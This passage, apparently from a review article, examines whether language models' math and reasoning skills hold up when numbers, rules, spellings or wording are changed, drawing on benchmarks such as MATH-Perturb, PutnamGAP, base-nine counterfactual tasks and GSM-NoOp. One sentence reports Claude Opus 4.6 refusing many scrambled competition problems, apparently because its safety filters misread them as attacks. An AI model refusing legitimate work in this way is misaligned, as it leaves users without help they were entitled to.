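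Luck probably mattered more under the test conditions, because the models weren't told to write out their working. Srivastava and colleagues expected the losses to shrink with better prompts. Some new instances could also be much harder than the originals. In one problem, two spinners have single-digit labels, and the task is to find how often their product is a two-digit even number. The published program can generate a version about ten-digit products of five-digit numbers instead. It can also give the first spinner more labels than the four sections described in the text. GPT-4 gave up on all three new instances, and the researchers concluded that its right answer to the original had been spurious, but the size of the numbers may explain the failures just as well.

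Another feature of the test inflated GPT-4's result. Of the 541 problems it solved in every version, 239 had no numbers or words that the researchers could vary, so their "new" instances were copies. Without those problems, GPT-4 kept 302 of 1,060, or 28%.

### Problems released for training

A year later, Huang and colleagues used a more direct measure in *MATH-Perturb*, with one changed version per problem and a separate score for the changed versions. They took 279 of the hardest MATH problems, and 12 PhD students with mathematical training wrote a simple perturbation of each, usually by changing the numbers. Every change had to alter the answer. The other half of the benchmark consists of hard perturbations. Eighteen models answered the problems without code or other tools.

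OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 94.3% on the originals and 95.0% on the changed problems. GPT-4o fell from 67.0% to 62.0%. The average drop across all 18 models was about 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues see it as a sign of progress that these drops are smaller than the earlier losses of 58% to 80%. Some of the difference is progress, but much of it may come from the scoring, which no longer requires four right answers in a row.

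The design also allows a comparison between problems that developers are meant to train on and problems they are meant to exclude from training. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training split and 115 from its test split.

| Model | Drop on training-split problems (points) | Drop on test-split problems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.6 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.5 | 7.0 |
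| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −1.7 |
| Average of all 18 | 4.2 | 0.1 |

The same people changed both groups of problems under the same rules. If the new numbers only made the arithmetic harder, the drop should be about the same in both groups. The difference of about 4 points is therefore an estimate of how much training on the original problem helps a model.

This estimate is rough. GPT-4o's drops amount to 13 of the 164 training-split problems and 1 of the 115 test problems. One model, MetaMath-13B, fell from 32% to 7% on the training-split problems, and without it the average drops are 3.0 and 0.3 points. The test problems are also public, so some developers may have trained on them by accident, which would hide part of the effect. That may have happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the model may just have been sensitive to the change in numbers.

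An accountant who tested a model on textbook exercises would overestimate how well it does on her own questions, though only by a few points for most of these models.

### Symbols, large numbers and clutter

In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) used university-level mathematics with no word problems. They expanded 100 seed problems (integrals, differential equations, series, limits and hypergeometric functions) into a collection of 35,368. The table shows how they changed one limit, as x goes to 0.

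| Change | Expression | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) | e^(1/4) |
| Symbolic | A · (2 tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²) | A · e^(C/4) |
| Numeric | The same, with A = 17, B = 91 and C = 57 | 17 · e^(57/4) |
| Equivalence | The seed with added factors that equal 1, such as sin²(Fx) + cos²(Fx) | e^(1/4) |

Each change is meant to keep the solution method the same. The average score across models fell from 74.6% on the seed problems to 46.8% on the whole collection. The percentages below are for models working without code.

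| Model | Seeds | Symbolic | Numeric | Equivalence | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |

Shalyt and colleagues suggest that the top three models have made a leap in robustness. These models still lose about 16 points on the whole collection, but they keep 82% to 83% of their seed accuracy, while GPT-4.1 keeps 62% and GPT-4o 42%. More than half of the collection consists of equivalence problems, however, and most of the advantage comes from those. On the numeric problems, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 both keep 82% of their seed accuracy. On a further 10,000 problems with two- and three-digit numbers, o4-mini keeps 81% and GPT-4.1 keeps 74%. The strong models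 are much better at simplifying cluttered expressions, but only somewhat better at coping with new numbers.

Some of that loss must come from harder calculations, since the new coefficients have up to ten digits. One group of problems avoids this difficulty by replacing every added symbol with 1, which leaves the mathematics and the answer unchanged. Accuracy still fell by 50% to 100% in some cases, so an unfamiliar appearance can be enough to make a model answer incorrectly.

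To test how much it helps to know the original, the researchers also put the seed problem and its answer in the prompt and asked models to solve a changed version. When all the added symbols were 1, which left the answer unchanged, scores rose by 2 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 27 for GPT-4o and 43.5 for Nvidia's Nemotron-Super. On versions with three added symbols or three-digit numbers, the same models gained 2, 5.1 and 6.8 points.

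With code, GPT-4o rose from 40% to 76% on the seeds and from 16.8% to 35.3% overall. Code did not help the best models; o4-mini fell from 78.1% to 76.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78.5% to 69.5%. One likely reason is that SymPy, a standard algebra package, solves only 39% of the collection by itself, so a strong model that hands it the whole problem may do worse than it would alone.

### Renamed variables and rewritten problems

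The Putnam Competition is a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) created PutnamGAP by making five new versions of each of the contest's 1,051 problems from 1938 to 2024, most of which ask for a proof. Four versions only rename the variables, using descriptive words, unrelated words, misleading words or random letters. For instance, the misleading version of a 1938 problem about the shape of a buoy calls the volume "surfacearea". The fifth version rewrites the problem so that the answer changes but the overall plan of the solution still works.

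All 18 models did worse on the rewritten problems. OpenAI's o3 scored 51.5% on the originals, 46.8% when random letters replaced the names, and 38.6% on the rewrites. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 18, scored 78.4%, 72.9% and 63.5% on the same three versions. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of even the strongest models is carrying a plan over to a new setting.

Many of the rewrites are harder, though. The best ratio of height to radius for the original buoy is 2√5/5, but for the rewritten one it is the solution t of 15t³ − 32t² + 96t − 128 = 0, about 1.552. To check for added difficulty, the researchers had another model compare each original with its rewrite without seeing any results. It judged 487 rewrites harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537, scores dropped by an average of 3.4 points, compared with about 10 on the full set, while the most damaging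 kind of renaming lowered scores by 2.0 points on the same problems. Models also scored lower on the originals of these 537, so relative losses are a fairer comparison. These were about 35% on the full set and 16% on the 537. If the judgements of difficulty are roughly right, added difficulty explains about half of the loss, and the remaining loss is not much larger than the loss from odd names.

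The renamed versions also show how unreliable models are on problems like these. Descriptive names, such as "radius" for r, lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point. Yet the models failed 30% of the problems they had solved under the original names. The average barely moved because they also solved nearly as many problems they had failed before. Clearer names can't have made that many of them too hard, so most of these reversals look like chance.

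This makes a single checked answer much weaker evidence than it was for grade-school problems. After one right answer to a Putnam problem, these models were right only 70% of the time on the same problem with different names, compared with 98% for Haiku 4.5 on another instance of a grade-school template. The two figures come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but one right answer will always be weaker evidence when a model only sometimes completes a long procedure.

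### Hard instances of an easy template

A procedure can also be reliable for most numbers and unreliable for a few. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for the numbers and names that cause errors, using 100 templates each from grade-school mathematics, finance and engineering. One finance template gives a company's tax expense and the tax it owed at the start and end of the year, and asks how much tax it paid in cash. If the expense is $40,000 and the amount owed rose from $6,000 to $9,000, the company paid $37,000.

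The search needs a measure of how hard an instance is for a particular model. The researchers collected 200 correct responses to other instances of the same template and recorded the model's internal activations as it wrote them. They then measured how far a new response lies from that group:

distance = (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)

Here h is the average activation over the new response, m is the mean for the correct responses, and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they normally vary in each direction. A large distance means the model is working in an unusual way for this template. The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 instances with the largest distances, and repeats this 15 times.

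After six rounds of the search, Llama-3.1-8B's median accuracy across the grade-school templates was zero on the instances that the search kept. Qwen-2.5-72B did 9.0% worse on all the instances that the search tried than on the original problems, but only 2.2% worse on the same number of random instances. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust, losing 2.3% under the search. All seven models date from 2024, so current models may not have equally large weak spots.

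Real questions may contain different numbers from the ones a template generates, so the accountant would do better to check a random sample of her clients' questions than to make up her own.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that a cruder distance, the number of edits needed to turn one written response into another, worked nearly as well as the one based on activations. Given one wrong and one right answer from Llama-3.1-8B, the wrong one had the larger edit distance 78% of the time on grade-school problems and 70% of the time on finance. The model's apparent confidence in its own words was little better than chance at telling them apart. So once she has a set of correct workings for a procedure, a new answer whose working looks very different is worth checking. She should count those checks separately from her random sample, because including them would make the error rate look too high.

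### The newest models

These studies tested few models from 2026. The best-known of these models appear in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which scrambled the text of problems without changing the mathematics. It applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American high-school competition. Some changes reverse the order of the words, write the problem back and forth across a grid or interleave it with a second problem. The prompt explains the rule for nearly all of the changes, so the model has to decode the text and then solve the problem.

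GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, and the researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. The accuracy of two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, fell by 53% and 47%. Even Gemini did much worse on some arrangements of the text. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

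The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini show that these models can read badly mangled text. The drops are weaker evidence about reasoning, because a model that decodes the text recovers the original problem and can still use a memorized answer.

In a second experiment, which is closer to ordinary work, Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on that problem when they had solved others first, while the proprietary models were less affected. For a model that gets worse in this way, the first 50 answers in a long session would be a poor guide to the rest, even if every question used the same procedure.

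Two other results cover 2026 models, but on small samples. Hao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100 Putnam problems. Its score fell from 58.8% to 47.1% when random letters replaced names, and from 56.6% to 32.9% on rewrites. Those figures leave out the many attempts that produced no usable answer, and they don't allow for the rewrites being harder. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) reworded 30 advanced problems and asked for proofs that a computer could check. GPT-5.4 proved only the original version of two problems and only the reworded version of one, which is far too few to show a difference.

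When only the numbers change, the gap in accuracy between original and altered problems has nearly closed for problems up to the level of high-school competitions. Haiku 4.5 lost very little accuracy on grade-school problems, and o1-mini and o1-preview lost none on the hardest problems in MATH. At university level, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 still lost accuracy, although some of their losses came from harder calculations. None of these studies tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 on university-level problems with new numbers, and all three already have successors.

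## Changing the rules of a task while keeping its method

A model can follow its usual steps when only the numbers in a task change, but a changed rule requires it to do at least one step differently, even if the overall method stays the same. An accountant faces such a change when a client's contract counts every month as 30 days, or when a country changes how it taxes dividends. She may have checked the model's work on many ordinary cases but not on any like these.

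In 2023 Wu and colleagues tested how much accuracy models lose when the rules change. They write a task as a function of an input and a set of background conditions:

y = f_w(x)

Here x is the input, y is the right output and w is the set of conditions that people normally leave unstated, such as numbers being in base ten. The number-swapping studies change x and keep w the same. Wu and colleagues changed w in eleven tasks, including addition, running computer programs, judging chess openings, logical deduction, drawing and finding guitar chords. The new conditions are unusual but plausible. For example, some musicians retune their guitars, and some programming languages number list items from 1 instead of 0.

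### Carrying in base nine

Base nine has the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right. To add 27 and 35, we start on the right. Seven plus five is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The left column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. In base ten, twelve is one ten and two left over, so the answer is 62. The steps are the same in both bases, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten.

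| Base | Seven plus five | 27 + 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | One eight and 4 left over | 64 |
| 9 | One nine and 3 left over | 63 |
| 10 | One ten and 2 left over | 62 |
| 11 | One eleven and 1 left over | 61 |
| 16 | Twelve, written C, with no carry | 5C |

A model that answers 62 to a base-nine addition problem may have carried wrongly or ignored the instruction to use base nine. Wu and colleagues added easy control questions, which they call comprehension checks, to help distinguish these errors. For addition, they asked what number comes next. The number after 18 is 19 in base ten but 20 in base nine. For programs that count positions from 1, one check asks for item 4 of the string "qrstu", which is "t" under the new rule and "u" in ordinary Python.

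### The 2023 results

The researchers tested four models. The strongest was a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the table shows its accuracy on five of the tasks when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | New rule | Ordinary rule (%) | New rule (%) | Comprehension check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Running a program | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
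| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Placing objects on a map | East and west swapped | 98.0 | 23.0 | 100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Misunderstanding the rule explains only a small part of these drops. GPT-4 failed the base-nine check 10% of the time. Even if it had got every sum wrong in those cases, its accuracy would have fallen by about 10 points, but it fell by nearly 60. Passing the check didn't mean that GPT-4 would follow the rule, though. When Wu and colleagues asked it to draw objects upside down, it could put a test line on the correct side of the picture and still draw a house the right way up.

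GPT-4 retained some ability in most tasks. It got 38.6% of base-nine sums right, far more than it could have by guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general skill at these tasks but also rely on narrower procedures that work only under the usual conditions. Chess is an exception. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4's 53.6% is within the range that chance would produce.

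### Common rules and nearby rules

GPT-4 scored 60.2% on addition in base eight but only 38.6% in base nine, even though nine is closer to ten. Programmers use base eight, while hardly anyone uses base nine. GPT-4 also did better in base 16, which programmers use too, than in base 11 (74.0% against 56.5%). Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that, for addition, how common a base is matters more than how close it is to base ten.

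The comparison between bases eight and nine is the most convincing, because both use only ordinary digits. The evidence from base 16 is less clear, because GPT-4's advantage there disappeared with longer numbers. On four-digit sums, it scored 9.1% in base 16, 8.9% in base 11 and 14.6% in base nine.

Other tasks give mixed evidence. PaLM-2, a Google model, placed objects more accurately when north and south were swapped (95%) than when they weren't (84%). The researchers suggest this is because some graphics software measures height downwards from the top of the screen. On a retuned guitar, GPT-4 did best with the most popular alternative tuning, but it got only 31 of 120 chords right with that tuning and 29 with the next best, so the difference means little. With the less common tunings, its accuracy generally fell the more the tuning differed from the standard one.

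If the same holds for financial rules, the accountant shouldn't assume that a small departure from normal practice is safe. A model might handle 30-day months well, since many financial contracts use them, and do badly with 29-day months. Its accuracy would depend more on how often a procedure appears in the training data than on how odd the procedure looks to her.

With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score in base nine rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and in base eight it reached 99.9%, the same as in base ten. Bases 11 and 16 ended at 86.9% and 88.7%. The improvement had nearly levelled off by then, as the last eight examples added only 2.6 points in base nine. A single example lowered the scores in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because those bases use letters as digits. Since examples fixed most of GPT-4's original failures in base nine, someone with an unusual rule to apply would do well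 to include several worked cases.

### What ordinary accuracy predicts

Accuracy under ordinary and altered rules tends to rise and fall together. In base ten, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right, 87.1% of three-digit sums and 83.4% of four-digit sums. In base nine, it got 38.6%, 32.2% and 14.6%. Chords that GPT-4 found hard on a normal guitar were also hard on a retuned one, and in most tasks the models that did better under the ordinary rule did better under the new one. Wu and colleagues infer that some of the models' skill carries over to the new rules, and that ordinary tests are still useful.

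This correlation is useful to the accountant if she can check only the ordinary version of a task. Suppose she has checked many ordinary loans and leases, and the model makes more mistakes with leases. She can then expect leases to be riskier than loans under unusual contracts too, and send those leases to a specialist first. But she can't expect the error rate to be the same as on ordinary contracts. GPT-4's error rate on sums, for example, was about 2% in base ten and 61% in base nine.

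The correlation is also least useful when ordinary accuracy is nearly perfect, as the addition scores of the four models show.

| Model | Base ten (%) | Base nine (%) | Base-nine comprehension check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.0 | 9.8 | 77.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 98.7 | 0.9 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 0.6 | 53.5 |

The first three models scored almost the same in base ten but very differently in base nine. Claude also often failed the comprehension check, so it may not have understood what base nine was. A model that is more accurate under the usual rules can even be less accurate under changed ones. GPT-4 placed 98% of the map objects correctly under the usual directions, compared with 84% for PaLM-2. When the researchers rotated the directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4 scored 9% and PaLM-2 91%.

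Base-ten accuracy falls more slowly than accuracy in other bases as numbers get longer, which Wu and colleagues also see as a sign of memorization. But a model that makes fewer errors per column would also lose accuracy more slowly, so the slower decline doesn't imply memorization. If GPT-4 had a fixed chance of getting each column right, doubling the number of columns would square its accuracy. In base nine, its 38.6% accuracy on two-digit sums predicts 14.9% on four-digit sums, close to the actual 14.6%. In base ten, the same calculation predicts 96%, but GPT-4 scored only 83.4%. That shortfall may be better evidence of memorization than the slower decline, since a model could remember many two-digit sums and still have to work out longer ones.

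### Whether the altered tasks are harder

Wu and colleagues concede that an altered task may be harder than the original. Base 11 has an extra digit, and numbers in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But length can't explain much of the drop, since GPT-4 did far better on four-digit sums in base 10 than on two-digit sums in base 9.

The objection is stronger for music. One task asks for a particular note of a famous melody, such as the fifth note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. GPT-4's score fell from 64.3% to 44.9%, and the extra step could account for some of that drop. Wu and colleagues reply that a model could also store the melody as a pattern of steps along the scale and read it off in any key. They argue that having to start from the usual key may itself be a sign that the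 model has learned the melody too narrowly. This is a reasonable point about what the model has learned, but the altered task is still longer for a model that works that way.

People also slow down under strange rules, and they make more mistakes if they have to hurry. Wu and colleagues accept this but expect people to succeed given enough time. They note that giving the model worked examples could count as giving it more time, and that a gap remained even with the examples. But they didn't test people, and there is reason to think people would also do worse on the logic task. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) note in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that human reasoning is more reliable when a problem's content supports the right conclusion.

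Some of the altered tasks may be too easy. To make a logic problem contradict common sense, Wu and colleagues might replace "dogs" with "headphones" in a set of statements about cute animals. A model could change the word back and solve the familiar problem without reasoning about headphones. They suspect this is why accuracy stayed fairly high on that task. Base-nine arithmetic has no such shortcut, because replacing a word doesn't change how columns carry.

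### Letter strings in an altered alphabet

Researchers who disagree about whether AI models can reason by analogy have collected the human data that Wu and colleagues lacked. In a typical problem, "abcd" changes to "abce", and the task is to change "ijkl" in the same way. Most people answer "ijkm", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 problems like this and found that it did at least as well as university students. They concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

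Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested that conclusion by changing the alphabet. In one version, "b" and "u" trade places, so the letter after "t" is "b", and "qrst" should change to "qrsb". Other versions reorder up to 20 letters or replace the letters with symbols. The prompt includes the whole alphabet, and the models could generally identify the letter before or after a given one.

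The researchers gave the problems to 263 people online and to three OpenAI models. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models got much worse when it changed, especially with symbols. On harder problems, which might also reverse the string or double every letter, the contrast was weaker because people and models all did badly. People got 36% right with one such complication and 26% with three.

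Lewis and Mitchell found a similar contrast with grids of digits. Each grid has nine cells, and the task is to work out the pattern and fill in the one blank cell, which is normally at the bottom right. When the researchers moved the blank, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either. GPT-4 could identify the blank's location in all nine positions, so the drop wasn't due to a failure to locate it.

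Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argue in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. To solve a problem in a shuffled alphabet, a model must work out how far apart two letters are in a printed list, and language models of that period counted badly. GPT-4 identified the distance between two letters of the new alphabet correctly only 10.8% of the time, even though the distance was never more than two places.

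The researchers therefore let GPT-4 write and run code. It had solved 21.7% of the problems without code, but with code it did about as well as 196 people who answered the same kinds of problem. The researchers didn't tell it to use code or that positions mattered. GPT-4 wrote short programs to look up the position of each letter, then worked out the pattern itself. When told not to run code, it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code. Thinking step by step without code helped only a little.

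GPT-4's errors were also similar to people's. If swapping the second and fourth letters of a scrambled string sorts it, a solver might think the rule is to swap those letters rather than to sort the string. About 38% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule like this, as did 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier work.

The match with human accuracy is only approximate. According to the 2024 preprint of the same paper, the researchers graded the code-writing model by hand on only 120 problems, which leaves a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The preprint also reports that GPT-4 got nine out of ten problems wrong when the task was to extend a string by skipping a letter. It used code to measure the gap only in the problem it got right, and in the other nine it answered as if the next letter simply followed.

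Both sides have a good case. Lewis and Mitchell showed that the models on their own were unreliable in a new alphabet, and Webb and colleagues found that counting was mostly to blame. If so, failures in a shuffled alphabet are weak evidence about how models handle analogies that need no counting. But counting doesn't obviously explain GPT-4's 33-point drop on the grids with a moved blank.

The dispute also shows a limit of comprehension checks. Models that can name the next letter may still be unable to measure gaps between letters reliably, and the altered problems require both. The accountant can usefully ask a quick question about a new rule ("how many days does this contract count in March?"), but a right answer is evidence only about that step. She should also use the model the same way in her checks as in her real work. If it can run code in only one of the two, the results won't carry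 over.

### Models that practise on problems with known answers

All of these models predate the reasoning models that people now use for most hard tasks. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This could teach a model general methods, or it could make the model even more likely to apply the usual rules when a task changes them.

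Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained two small open models on competition problems from MATH, then tested them on problems with changed rules. One altered problem requires adding and subtracting before multiplying and dividing, so 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones. The model with 3 billion scored 64.2% and 36.0%. On the order-of-operations problem, a model still calculated in the usual order.

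Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the altered problems, so some could be faulty. Three PhD students checked 50 of them and judged about 95% solvable and 93% unambiguous, which leaves too few bad problems to explain a drop of 34 points. But the altered problems came from only part of the ordinary set, and that part may have been harder or easier than the rest. Chen and colleagues also don't report how the models did on altered problems before the training, so their result can't show whether reinforcement learning on ordinary problems helped or hurt. It does show that the training didn't make these models reliable under new rules.

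Training on a different kind of problem had better results. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave models short programs that depend on a hidden number and asked what each program would have returned if one of its other inputs had been different. The models first had to work out the hidden number from the program's actual output: if a program subtracts 10 from the number and returns −4, the number must be 6. Models trained by reinforcement learning on such programs scored 1.5 to 2 times as high as before on programs with unfamiliar structures, and they also improved on word problems with a hidden fee or extra item. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions improved on familiar programs but got worse on unfamiliar ones. So reinforcement learning can teach a skill that carries over to new problems, at least when the practice problems require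 that skill.

Vashishtha and colleagues also object to the name "counterfactual task". In the theory of causation, answering a counterfactual question means first inferring hidden facts from what happened, then working out what would have happened otherwise. Base-nine addition has no hidden facts, so they class tasks like it as interventions, where the solver changes a condition and works forward. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 lost 25% to 40% of their accuracy when they had to infer a hidden number instead of reading it in the prompt. Because that loss comes from the added step, it shouldn't count as evidence about how models handle changed rules.

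### Respelled languages

Two benchmarks presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, tested stronger models. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in a language the student probably doesn't know, with translations, and the student has to work out the grammar from these examples and translate more. But a model may have learned the language in training, and then it can translate without working out the grammar.

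To prevent this, the researchers respelled each language in up to six ways that keep its grammar intact. In the Turkish problem, the vowel in the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel of the word. The ending is "-siz" after "e" or "i" and "-suz" after "o" or "u". A respelling can swap "e" with "o" and "i" with "u", so that "evsiz" (homeless) becomes "ovsuz", and a student can still find the pattern. If it changed "e" to "o" but left "i" alone, the vowels would no longer match in the same way and the problem might become impossible. People with experience of linguistics olympiads wrote the rules for every respelling, and two medallists from the international competition checked a sample.

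The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. GPT-5 had the top score on the respelled ones, 48%, with 81% on the easiest level and about 31% on the hardest.

This drop has at least two causes, one of which is that unfamiliar spelling makes a problem harder for anyone. When Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people an original or a respelled problem, those given the respelled version did 5.7% worse. The test used only six fairly easy problems, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the models' 11-point drop, but it suggests that lost knowledge isn't the whole explanation.

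Prior knowledge clearly contributes to the models' scores. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an older model, the problems without the information needed to solve them. It still got 8% of the original answers right, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. For one question it wrote correct Welsh, "Aeth meddyg i Gymru" ("A doctor went to Wales"), without the examples that would let a student work it out. Models also did worse on respelled versions of the 2025 Olympiad problems, which were unpublished at the time of the test. They couldn't have memorized those problems, so knowledge of the languages must be enough to raise a score.

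Base-nine addition tests whether a model can carry out a method under a new rule. The respelled problems also test whether the model used the method on the original problems, since some of those answers look derived but come from memory.

### Altered puzzles

The other benchmark, *HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2025), changes ten familiar types of puzzle, including Sudoku and Minesweeper. Some of its 5,250 puzzles are larger or have fewer clues, some have no solution, and others change the rules or the appearance. In one kind of Sudoku, for example, the digits on each diagonal must all be different, and in another, letters replace the digits.

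All 21 models did worse on the altered collection than on the original puzzles. GPT-5 was the best of the closed models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the best of the open ones. Much of the overall drop comes from puzzles that are harder, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of changing the rules. The new rules usually add difficulty too, since a standard solving program that Liang and colleagues ran on the puzzles with changed rules generally had to do more work than on the originals. Open models also had a fixed limit on how much they could write before answering, and an unfinished solution counted as wrong, which would lower their scores most on long puzzles.

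One change to Minesweeper comes closer to a fair test. Normally, the number in a square is the count of mines around it. In the altered game, it is the count of clusters of mines around it, so three mines might give a 2 if two of them touch. Liang and colleagues also added clues, and the solving program then needed fewer decisions than on the ordinary puzzles, but large models still did worse on the altered ones.

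Even here, the new rule may be harder for a language model than for a solving program. Counting clusters requires tracking which mines touch, while ordinary Minesweeper only requires counting mines. Liang and colleagues also note this, and conclude that the task goes beyond the models' "simple pattern-matching capabilities". The result doesn't settle whether the models knew only a narrow version of Minesweeper or had trouble with the extra tracking. Testing whether they understood the rule on single squares would have helped distinguish the two.

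The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, so the studies don't show how much accuracy the frontier models of 2026 lose when a rule changes. GPT-4's 38.6% accuracy in base nine is a poor basis for an estimate, especially for a model that can run code, since a one-line program converts numbers between bases. The results on respelled languages are more informative, because GPT-5 still got more than half of the questions wrong and there is no such easy conversion for them.

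## Small edits that test whether a model checks that its method applies

Using a procedure correctly requires both carrying out its steps and recognising when they fit the problem. An accountant who depreciates a plot of land is wrong even if her arithmetic is correct, because land doesn't wear out. When researchers change only the numbers in a problem, they test whether a model can carry out the steps, since the same steps fit every instance. Counterfactual tasks do call for different steps, but researchers state the new rule in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to notice that the usual steps no longer fit.

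Researchers change a few words or digits of a familiar problem, without pointing out the change, to test whether a model recognises when its method applies. The problem about the coat that cost 80 pounds before its discount is one example.

### An irrelevant clause

In one word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

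The problem comes from GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh and colleagues made in 2024 by adding inconsequential clauses to their GSM-Symbolic templates. (A "no-op" is a programming instruction that does nothing.) This is a milder test than the coat because the original method still gives the right answer. The added clause can only prompt the model to add a step, subtracting the exceptions, that is right in many school problems but wrong here. Even so, the clauses reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%, and Phi-3-mini's by more than 65 percentage points.

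Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on problems in which every piece of information mattered, and had learned to turn every statement into an operation. For instance, a mention of a discount often led a model to multiply, whatever the context. The researchers then put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, with different numbers and without the extra clause, so that the model only had to repeat the steps. This didn't solve the problem for the stronger models they tried, though some models that scored lower on ordinary questions improved a lot.

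Another explanation is that the clauses weren't clearly irrelevant. Someone told that five kiwis were small may wonder why it was mentioned. The March 2026 re-run of GSM-Symbolic tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released GSM-NoOp, so Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and passed only 117.

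One clause that passed describes a bulk discount on 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. One that failed describes a review that found three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points instead of three. Anyone who accepts this correction will change the player's total and get an answer that differs from the answer key.

On the full set of 945 questions, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. On the 117 audited questions, the models lost 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The re-run used the version of GPT-4o that was current when GSM-NoOp came out, so its drop must have disappeared because of the choice of clauses rather than progress since 2024.

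This is good evidence that much of the original drop came from ambiguity, but it has limits. A model wrote the clauses, and they may differ from the ones that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. With 117 questions, a real drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The auditors also agreed poorly. Opus 4.6 audited the same clauses and passed 36% of them, against GPT-5.5's 12%, and their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. (The drops were indistinguishable from zero on either auditor's selection.)

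Another problem is that both auditors are language models. If a clause tends to mislead models, a model auditor may also wrongly label it relevant, so the filter could have removed the hard clauses along with the ambiguous ones. The kiwi problem might be an example, since the answer is a count and the size of the kiwis doesn't affect it. Human auditors could settle this by labelling the same 945 clauses.

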